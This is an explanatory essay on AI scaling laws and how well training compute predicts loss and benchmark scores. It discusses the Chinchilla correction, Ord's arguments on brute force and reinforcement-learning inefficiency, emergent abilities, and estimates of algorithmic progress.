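| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The old constants recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio its other two methods of analysis also suggested. The range Hoffmann and colleagues gave for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors then explained that the team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the fitting software stop too early. Rounding *β* down to 0.28 in the printed paper also made the fit worse.

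So the correction changed the formula but not the practical advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later introduced errors into the model sizes deliberately, in four ways, and the main results held even when the errors were fairly large.

Companies nevertheless train well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a company that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for its users. The company would use 28% less compute in total by training a model less than half that size on 2.84 times as much text. Meta went further, training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data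 Contamination?* (2024). A larger model trained on less text with the same compute would have a lower loss, so a chart of loss against compute for commercial models partly reflects business decisions.

### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

A curve drawn through finished runs is weaker evidence than a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that worked. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

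$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

This is the simple form of the scaling law, with a negative exponent *b*, plus a floor *c* that no amount of compute removes. The engineers measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, which they had kept out of the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any results from it, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

Since GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times GPT-2's compute, OpenAI could work out its loss from runs no bigger than GPT-2's.

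This is the best public evidence for the link between compute and loss, and it fits the strict reading of "alone" because the method stayed the same from the small models to the large one. But OpenAI published a chart without the values of *a*, *b* or *c*, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The evidence is also a single forecast, and a company has less reason to publish one that fails. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems as well, but warned that certain abilities "remain hard to predict".

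Nobody has a good explanation of why loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues called the relation to size and compute "especially mysterious", and five years later *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open. The curve has held over a very wide range, but without a theory, forecasters have no principled way to predict where it will stop holding.

### Ord's charge of brute force

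Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in the essay "The Scaling Paradox" (January 2025) that even if the scaling laws hold, the improvements they predict are surprisingly small for the resources required. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion of this essay and its sequels, summarises the paradox by saying that scaling has been a huge success, yet the laws that inspired it show "extremely poor returns to scale".

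Ord starts with a chart from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line as compute increases, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before. Computer scientists usually take this pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least for the method in use. It is typical of brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution. Someone guessing a password this way has to do 26 times as much work for each extra letter.

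Kaplan's law for loss is less severe than that. Ord uses 1/*L*, the reciprocal of the loss, as a measure of accuracy. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the compute it needs grows as some fixed power of what they want from it, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that AI companies have halved the error once by using a million times as much compute. He said another halving would take a further million-fold increase, and after that "probably it's game over".

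On this view, better methods don't help as much as they seem to. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, every result takes less compute, but the next gain still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. On a chart, the curve shifts sideways but keeps its shape. Ord compares this with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. Even if researchers keep making it three times faster, its running time still grows exponentially.

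### What a fall in loss is worth

Halving the loss is an odd target, because no model can eliminate all of it. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this with a thought experiment. If someone added a string of random tokens to every passage, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount. Each improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the loss, even though no model had become worse. They suggested that a more meaningful measure would be how far the loss is above the lowest achievable level, and that even a small reduction in this distance might significantly improve quality.

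The repaired Chinchilla formula makes it possible to do the sum again on that basis. If a laboratory splits its compute in the best way, the distance between *L* and the floor *E* shrinks as

$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\approx C^{-0.178}$$

A 70-fold increase in compute is now estimated to remove 53% of the reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that scaling can eliminate. Under Kaplan's law, the same increase removes 19% of the total loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, while halving the total loss under Kaplan's law takes a million times.

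On logarithmic axes, DeepMind's curve of loss against compute is not quite straight, and gains require more compute than a power law would predict. Ord counts this as further bad news, but a floor also explains it. Any curve with a floor bends this way as it approaches the floor, even while the removable part of the loss shrinks at a steady rate. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because compute has to grow as roughly the 5.6th power of the improvement, which is steep by the standards of computer science.

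The 20th power also depends on the choice of measure. Kaplan measured loss in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. Many researchers prefer to report perplexity, *e*^*L*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. At a loss of 3 nats, perplexity is about 20. Under Kaplan's law, cutting perplexity to 10 takes about 190 times the compute, while halving the loss takes about a million times. The experiments don't establish either one as the true measure of quality.

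A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The repaired formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a drop of 1.3%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 higher on BIG-bench. DeepMind's other changes to the training may have lowered Chinchilla's loss further than the formula shows, but the drop would still have been a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall and give no indication of the particular technologies behind it.

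Comparing the same two models also gives the critics some support. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on MMLU's questions about college mathematics and formal logic, and on BIG-bench's tests of mathematical induction and logical arguments. Each topic has few questions, so these results could be due to chance. They would also appear if a model had lowered its average loss mainly by learning more facts, a weakness Branwen conceded in the original argument for scaling.

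### Expensive methods that work

Ord's essay does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. According to Ord, the scaling laws impressed researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei because compute had so much room to grow. A system that could do half of all human labour would be worth thousands of times the cost of the largest experiments then under way. If each generation of models also earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep scaling until something other than money limits it.

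OpenAI makes roughly this case for its own spending, which one participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarized as the claim that costs rise exponentially but so does the value of the results. The participant also gave an obvious objection, that if people earn a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth only twice as much, which won't cover a more than twofold increase in compute. The participant found this objection too simple, and it probably is, since finishing a whole project can be worth far more than finishing its first half. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of thresholds, where a query costing $100,000 solves an open research problem that a $100 query would never solve. In July 2026, Wiblin and Ord discussed an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, a result Ord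 considered impressive.

Ord is more doubtful about ordinary customers. Many pay about a dollar a day, and few could pay a thousand. So the economic reply looks strongest for research and software, where a better answer can justify almost any amount of compute, and weakest for consumer chatbots.

The experiments most directly contradict Ord's claim that better methods don't change the shape of the curve. If laboratories had kept following Kaplan's advice and let training text grow only as *C*^0.27, the repaired Chinchilla formula implies that the shortage of text would eventually dominate, and the extra loss from it would shrink only as *C*^(−0.099). Each halving would then take about 1,100 times the compute instead of 49. Hoffmann and colleagues improved the exponent just by changing how compute was split between model size and training text. The design of the network can matter in a similar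 way. Kaplan and colleagues found that an older type, the LSTM, matched transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later words. Ord allows for discoveries like these, and points out that the human mind reaches general intelligence without reading the internet, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. But someone has to find it, so this argument supports at best the loose reading of "alone".

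Ord argues that scaling is inefficient, not that it cannot work. The chess program that beat Kasparov was brute force by almost anyone's definition. An inefficient method succeeds if people can afford enough compute to reach the goal. Epoch AI thought that a training run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute was feasible by 2030. Under the repaired formula, a run of that size would leave about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor, assuming there is enough text and the formula holds far beyond the models used to fit it. Kaplan's law gives a loss 37% lower than GPT-4's. Neither formula includes a measure of general intelligence, so neither can show whether these losses would be low enough to produce it.

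To show that scaling *cannot* work, a critic would need a different argument, for example that some necessary ability does nothing to improve text prediction. Ord comes closest to making one in a later clarification, collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*. He says the gains from compute are steady but "naturally time-limited", because exponential growth in inputs has to end, and that this growth may be hiding basic flaws in the way models learn. The suspicion is reasonable, but the scaling experiments can't test it because they compare models that all learn in much the same way.

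### Does reinforcement learning scale worse?

The scaling laws discussed so far concern pretraining. Reasoning models also need reinforcement learning (RL), and Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a massive shift towards it after GPT-4. Each operation should teach the model less in RL than in pretraining, because pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

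In November 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, tried to measure the effect using charts that OpenAI had published. Two charts from the o1 launch showed scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, one with longer thinking at test time and the other with more RL. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fitted this estimate well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

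Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies suggested that a 100-fold increase in training compute, about one GPT generation, improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same improvement, so the equivalent increase in RL compute is 1,000 squared, or a million-fold.

The RL figure of 1,000,000 is uncertain. One of the two studies behind the conversion measured programs that play board games, and the calculation squares any error in the conversion. If a GPT generation were equivalent to a 300-fold increase in test-time compute, the RL figure would fall to 90,000. The comparison of slopes is more reliable, though it comes mostly from one company's charts and a single kind of mathematics problem.

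Despite this, RL has produced gains with little added compute, because laboratories started from such a small amount of RL. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to get there soon, and thought that after one or two more jumps in RL compute, further gains would require large increases in total compute.

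One good objection to the forum version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, came from a commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob. He pointed out that getting little information from each operation can't by itself explain RL's flatter slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, its curve would shift sideways but keep its shape. Ord makes the same argument in reverse about algorithmic progress. Jacob expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, whereas Ord had estimated 3 times as many. For one GPT generation, Jacob's estimate implies a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a million-fold increase under Ord's.

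Ord accepted the point and suggested a mechanism that could change the slope. As the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the model's attempts grew steadily longer, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If each round of training uses steadily more compute in this way, total compute grows as the square of the number of rounds, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds. This would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. Jacob replied that controlling the length of the attempts might prevent this. If that works, it would be another method that improves the exponent.

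Another commenter thought that comparing slopes missed the main benefit of RL, which is that it raises the point at which extra thinking time stops helping a model. Few people would expect an older model to match GPT-5 just by thinking for longer. Ord agreed that RL lets models make use of longer reasoning, and argued that most of its value comes from this, so the company has to pay for the gain each time the model answers.

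Until late 2025, public research offered little evidence to settle such disputes. Teams used software that differed in many small ways, and contradictory findings often appeared one after another. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how RL performance scales with compute, as Kaplan and Hoffmann had done for pretraining. It fits performance to an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. Some choices in the training recipe move the ceiling, while others mainly affect how much compute it takes to reach it. With a stable recipe, the early part of a run was enough to predict the results of a much longer one.

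These findings favour the loose reading of "alone" over the strict one. RL can be predictable, as pretraining is, but adding compute to a fixed recipe leads to a plateau, and getting past it takes a better recipe. The findings also suggest that the slope Ord measured is specific to the recipes OpenAI was using in 2024 and 2025, rather than a constant of RL in general.

Ord's forecasts have stayed cautious. In February 2026, Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing" from 2027, with room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in RL compute. In July, Wiblin reported that Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, though Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Astra came out that September, but Epoch AI estimated only its total compute, not how much of the growth went into RL. Ord's forecast for 2027 is still untested.

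Ord also pointed out that RL works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that companies train most heavily on the tasks they care about. A rise in benchmark scores may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it was when nearly all the compute went into predicting text.

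## How well compute predicts benchmark scores

The second step in the argument for compute is that lower loss raises benchmark scores. Forecasting those scores also requires the rise to be regular enough to extrapolate.

### Scores from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Researchers have tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on four of the same multiple-choice benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the broadest, MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, and in WinoGrande it chooses which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

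The models received different amounts of help. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the question. In a few-shot test, it also contains some solved examples. A fine-tuned model gets extra training on similar questions before the test.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 32.4% (fine-tuned, 2020) | 43.9% (few-shot) | 86.4% (5 examples) | 34.5% for non-specialists, about 90% for experts |
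| HellaSwag | 25% | 50.9% (zero-shot, 2021) | 78.9% (zero-shot), 79.3% (few-shot) | 95.3% (10 examples) | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 59.4% (zero-shot, 2021) | 70.2% (zero-shot), 77.7% (few-shot) | 87.5% (5 examples) | 94.0% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, hard set | about 25% | 25.8% (GPT-2 Large, 25 examples, 2023 or later) | 51.4% (zero-shot), 51.5% (few-shot) | 96.3% (25 examples) | – |

Except for MMLU, the GPT-3 scores come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model. The GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's technical report. GPT-2's zero-shot scores come from Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, the documentation for a rival model. *GPT-J 6B* warns that differences in software and wording might prevent direct comparison of such scores.

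The MMLU row is the least fair comparison, and it understates the gain. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on other question sets and on some MMLU questions set aside from the test, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were given only a few examples. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 would probably have scored about as well as random guessing. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists 26.1% for GPT-2 Large, a smaller version, with five examples and no fine-tuning.

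The comparison closest to like-for-like is between GPT-2 and GPT-3 without examples, where scores rose by 28 points on HellaSwag and 11 on WinoGrande. GPT-4 was given examples, but examples had raised GPT-3's score by only 0.4 points on HellaSwag and 7.5 on WinoGrande. All the GPT-4 scores in the table are for the base model, so none of them are due to post-training. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but it had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

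### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI also gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the same exams written for people, and estimated the percentage of human test-takers that GPT-4 outscored.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school entry) | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE verbal (graduate school entry) | about 63rd | about 99th |
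| GRE writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC (high school) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature (high school) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

These are scores for the post-trained model. On the multiple-choice questions, the base model did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the ability came mainly from pretraining. This supports the case for compute, at least on multiple-choice questions. Progress was much smaller on the essays and programming contests, where a model has to produce its own answer.

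The bar exam is an exception, since half of the marks are for essays, and its percentile is the least reliable number in the table. OpenAI gave no source for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is near the 90th percentile only on charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among first-time candidates, and the 45th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored higher than about 15% of those who passed.

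Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. The essay marks are less reliable, because the graders had neither the official rubric nor training in how to use it. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with a carefully built prompt.

The correction lowers GPT-4 from the top tenth to near the middle of the people who become lawyers. It changes the comparison between models much less, because the same method puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, 60 percentile points below GPT-4.

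### Predicting the largest models from smaller ones

Benchmark scores can rise steeply with compute and still be hard to predict. David Owen tested how predictable they are in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), using MMLU and BIG-bench results from 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute.

Owen first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the amount of compute that would have reached the same loss with the best split between size and data. This makes training runs comparable even if some divided compute poorly between size and data. Under the repaired Chinchilla formula, for example, GPT-3's scaled compute would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used.

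Next he fitted an S-curve from scaled compute to score, because a score can't go below guessing for long or above 100%:

$$s(x)=g+\frac{h-g}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here *x* is the logarithm of compute, *g* is the lowest score, *h* is the highest, *m* is the point halfway up the curve and *k* sets the curve's steepness. Owen preferred curves with few adjustable numbers because he had only tens of data points for each task.

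Finally, Owen back-tested the curve by hiding the models with the most scaled compute, fitting the curve to the others, and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores. For averages over many tasks, such as BIG-bench Hard (a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks), predictions one order of magnitude ahead in compute missed by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. Single tasks were much harder to predict. The full paper reports an average error of 18 points for them, although predictions for more than half the tasks were within 10 points and the method beat chance and a simple per-task average.

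MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 while compute rose about 70-fold, which works out to 23 points for each tenfold increase. A prediction error of 6 points would be about a quarter of that. This is accurate enough to show that the trend is real, but not to predict whether the next model will match experts or fall a little short.

Owen's method assumes that loss determines score, whatever mix of model size and data produced it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text with the same architecture. When a small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained for less time had the same loss, they scored about the same on 12 tests in English and Chinese. This is good evidence for the second link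 in the argument for compute. But all the models shared the same data and architecture, so it doesn't follow that two companies' models with the same loss would have the same abilities.

Owen could also see all the scores when he chose his method, so his back-test wasn't a forecast. OpenAI, by contrast, registered predictions for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training had finished. It based them on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, which these models solved too rarely for it to estimate a success rate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, a measure that shows improvement even when a model goes from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than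 expected on the easiest.

### The forecast for BIG-bench

Owen also forecast that if the trend continued, models would pass the human level on BIG-bench, which he put at 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26.

This is hard to check. GPT-4 used about a third as much compute as the first figure, and OpenAI withheld its BIG-bench score after finding parts of the test in the training data. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since reached or passed the second figure, by Epoch AI's estimates of raw compute, but developers now compete mostly on newer and harder tests.

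The closest later evidence is in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that the best models built with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining can reach 70% on BIG-bench Hard. That is 10 points below Owen's threshold, with a sixtieth of the compute. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Owen fitted a curve to typical models and Zhang and colleagues looked only at the best ones after post-training. Still, Owen's forecast more likely underestimated performance than overestimated it, because a curve fitted to models from early 2023 doesn't account for later improvements in method.

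### Why averages are easier to predict

Benchmark scores depend partly on luck. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points on a 100-question subject, compared with 0.4 points on the full 14,079-question test.

Tasks also improve at different times. Suppose 100 tasks each go from complete failure to complete success at a particular amount of compute, and these thresholds are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. The average score then rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could predict that average almost perfectly without knowing which 20 tasks models would master next.

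Real results have some of this unevenness. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would score. GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for high-school students, from 30 to 60 out of 150. On the AMC 10, the version for younger students, it did worse than GPT-3.5, scoring 30 against 36. On some tasks, scores fell for a while as models got larger. This happened on Hindsight Neglect, where a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

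A predictable average is therefore no answer to a critic who says that models lack some particular ability.

### Sudden abilities

Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow are the hardest to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would miss it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10^23 FLOP, five times as much. On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%.

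Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, especially support the case for compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its one-directional design was the cause and suggested that a model able to read in both directions might do better. Google then trained PaLM, which also reads in only one direction, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance.

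Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the way researchers keep score. In their words, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, a model gets credit only if all ten are right, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the chance of getting any one digit right by 10 points. If the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the tenth power of the chance for one digit:

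| Compute | Chance for one digit | Chance for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while the last column shows almost no progress for two orders of magnitude and then jumps. A researcher who recorded the digits could have predicted the jump.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell steadily as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the sudden jumps in scores, because abilities also appeared abruptly on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't predict from the falling loss when scores would start to rise.

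Du and colleagues tested the multiple-choice case directly. On 8 of their 12 tests, scores improved from the beginning. On MMLU, its Chinese equivalent and two versions of GSM8K, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. The threshold remained on MMLU and its Chinese equivalent when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount.

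A second smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Du and colleagues don't accept this as progress on the task, and the score can indeed improve without a model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that gives 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

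The scoring rule explains some sudden abilities but probably not all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several smooth measures at once, and says that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves allowed for some genuine jumps. The cause may not matter much to users, because a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and gradual improvement can therefore produce a real jump in usefulness. But the cause matters a great deal to forecasters, who need a smooth quantity to extrapolate and may not have one where every model is guessing. Owen's curves likewise failed to predict steep rises from the scores of weak models.

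### Predicting across model families

Owen had to fit one curve to models from different developers, even though some developers get much more out of their compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) handles this by relating compute to a measure of ability, and then relating that measure to the benchmark score.

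They took the results of 77 base models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, on a set of standard tests. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and three weighted averages of the scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, this ability measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

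$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

*S* is the ability of model *m*, and *C* is its training compute. For each model family *f*, the constant *θ* sets how much ability rises with each tenfold increase in compute, and *ν* sets where the line starts. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to convert *S* to the score on a harder task.

The method made several predictions that Owen's approach would have struggled with. It predicted some supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using only models below the level of GPT-3.5, it also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The team published its fitted curves in advance so that they could be tested against later models.

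For GPT-4, however, Ruan and colleagues based their prediction on its scores on simpler tests, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used. That result shows that scores on some tests predict scores on others. Compute enters their method only through the line relating it to scores within each model family, and these lines differ. A forecaster who knows that a laboratory used 10^24 FLOP can therefore infer little about its model without also knowing whose methods it used.

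### The best score a given amount of compute can reach

Zhang and colleagues used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the upper limit of scores rather than the average. They defined this limit as the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on difficult competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An S-curve again fitted the relationship between compute and scores well, including for leading commercial models on GPQA.

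They also tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and measuring the share of models from the next period that scored below it. On four of the six tests, that share was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept scoring above the boundary.

This test is easier than Owen's. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so including compute improved the predictions, but those made without it were still fairly close. Zhang and colleagues also compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so they didn't test whether their boundary holds for larger amounts.

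For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on the difficult mathematics test rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this improvement presumably came from training models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute. But the difference between the two tests suggests that factual knowledge still depends heavily on scale, while developers have found other ways to improve mathematical reasoning.

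Post-training affects how well compute predicts scores. Base models came close to the boundary of attainable scores on MMLU-Pro but were well below it in mathematics and instruction following. More compute quite often went with a lower score among base models, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. This pattern fits poorly with the strict reading of "alone", under which compute should reliably predict the base model's own score. It fits the loose reading better, since compute seems to determine how well a model can perform after good post-training.

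A close fit between compute and scores is therefore a correlation among models built in similar ways, and it can fail when the method changes. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU in 2020 with 11 billion parameters, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% with 175 billion. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA later beat GPT-3 on the same test with less compute because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

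Fitting a curve also requires a test on which some models score above chance. MMLU became useful for this only when GPT-3 scored above the 25% expected from guessing. A forecaster in 2019 with GPT-2's results would have had a flat line at 25%, which gives no indication of where an S-curve would start to rise. Forecasters now have the same problem with any ability that no current model has begun to show, or that nobody has yet written a test for. When scores approach a test's maximum, the curve flattens even if the models are still improving.

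## Separating compute from other causes of progress

While training compute grew, developers also changed their data, network designs and post-training, and later gave models time to reason and better harnesses. A curve of scores against compute combines the effects of all these changes. To find compute's share, researchers have to estimate how much the other changes would have raised scores without the added compute.

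### Measuring algorithmic progress

The usual method is to pick a level of performance and track how much training compute it takes to reach it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A year contains one and a half such periods, so the annual gain is

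$$2^{12/8}\approx 2.8$$

or roughly 3 times a year. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods.

Multiplying the two gives effective compute. Suppose a laboratory starts with a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, and for two years its compute grows fourfold a year while its methods improve threefold a year:

$$4^2\times 3^2 = 16\times 9 = 144$$

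The new run uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and does as well as the old methods would have done with 2.9 × 10^27. On a logarithmic scale, added compute accounts for 56% of the gain and better methods for 44%.

That split depends on the figure of 3, which is uncertain. Epoch AI tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates was compatible with the data. A later calculation with updated data gave an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Parker Whitfill also objected that the study treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, which is untrue, and argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

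Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the rate was probably around a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of about 4. At a factor of 10 a year, compute's share of the gain in the two-year example falls from 56% to 38%.

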